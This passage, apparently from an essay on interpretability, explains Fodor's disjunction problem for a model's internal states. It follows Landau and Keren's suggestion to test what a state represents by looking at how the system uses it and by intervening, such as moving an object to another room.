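Landau and Keren describe a related difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If an internal state becomes active for dogs and also for horses in poor light, we can't tell from correlation alone whether it represents dogs or "dogs or badly lit horses". They suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state and how the state contributes to success or failure at a task. In a version of the album where each object appeared in only one room, the same state would track both the object and the lighting. To find out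 which one the model was using, we could move an object to another room and see whether the model's behaviour followed the object or the lighting.
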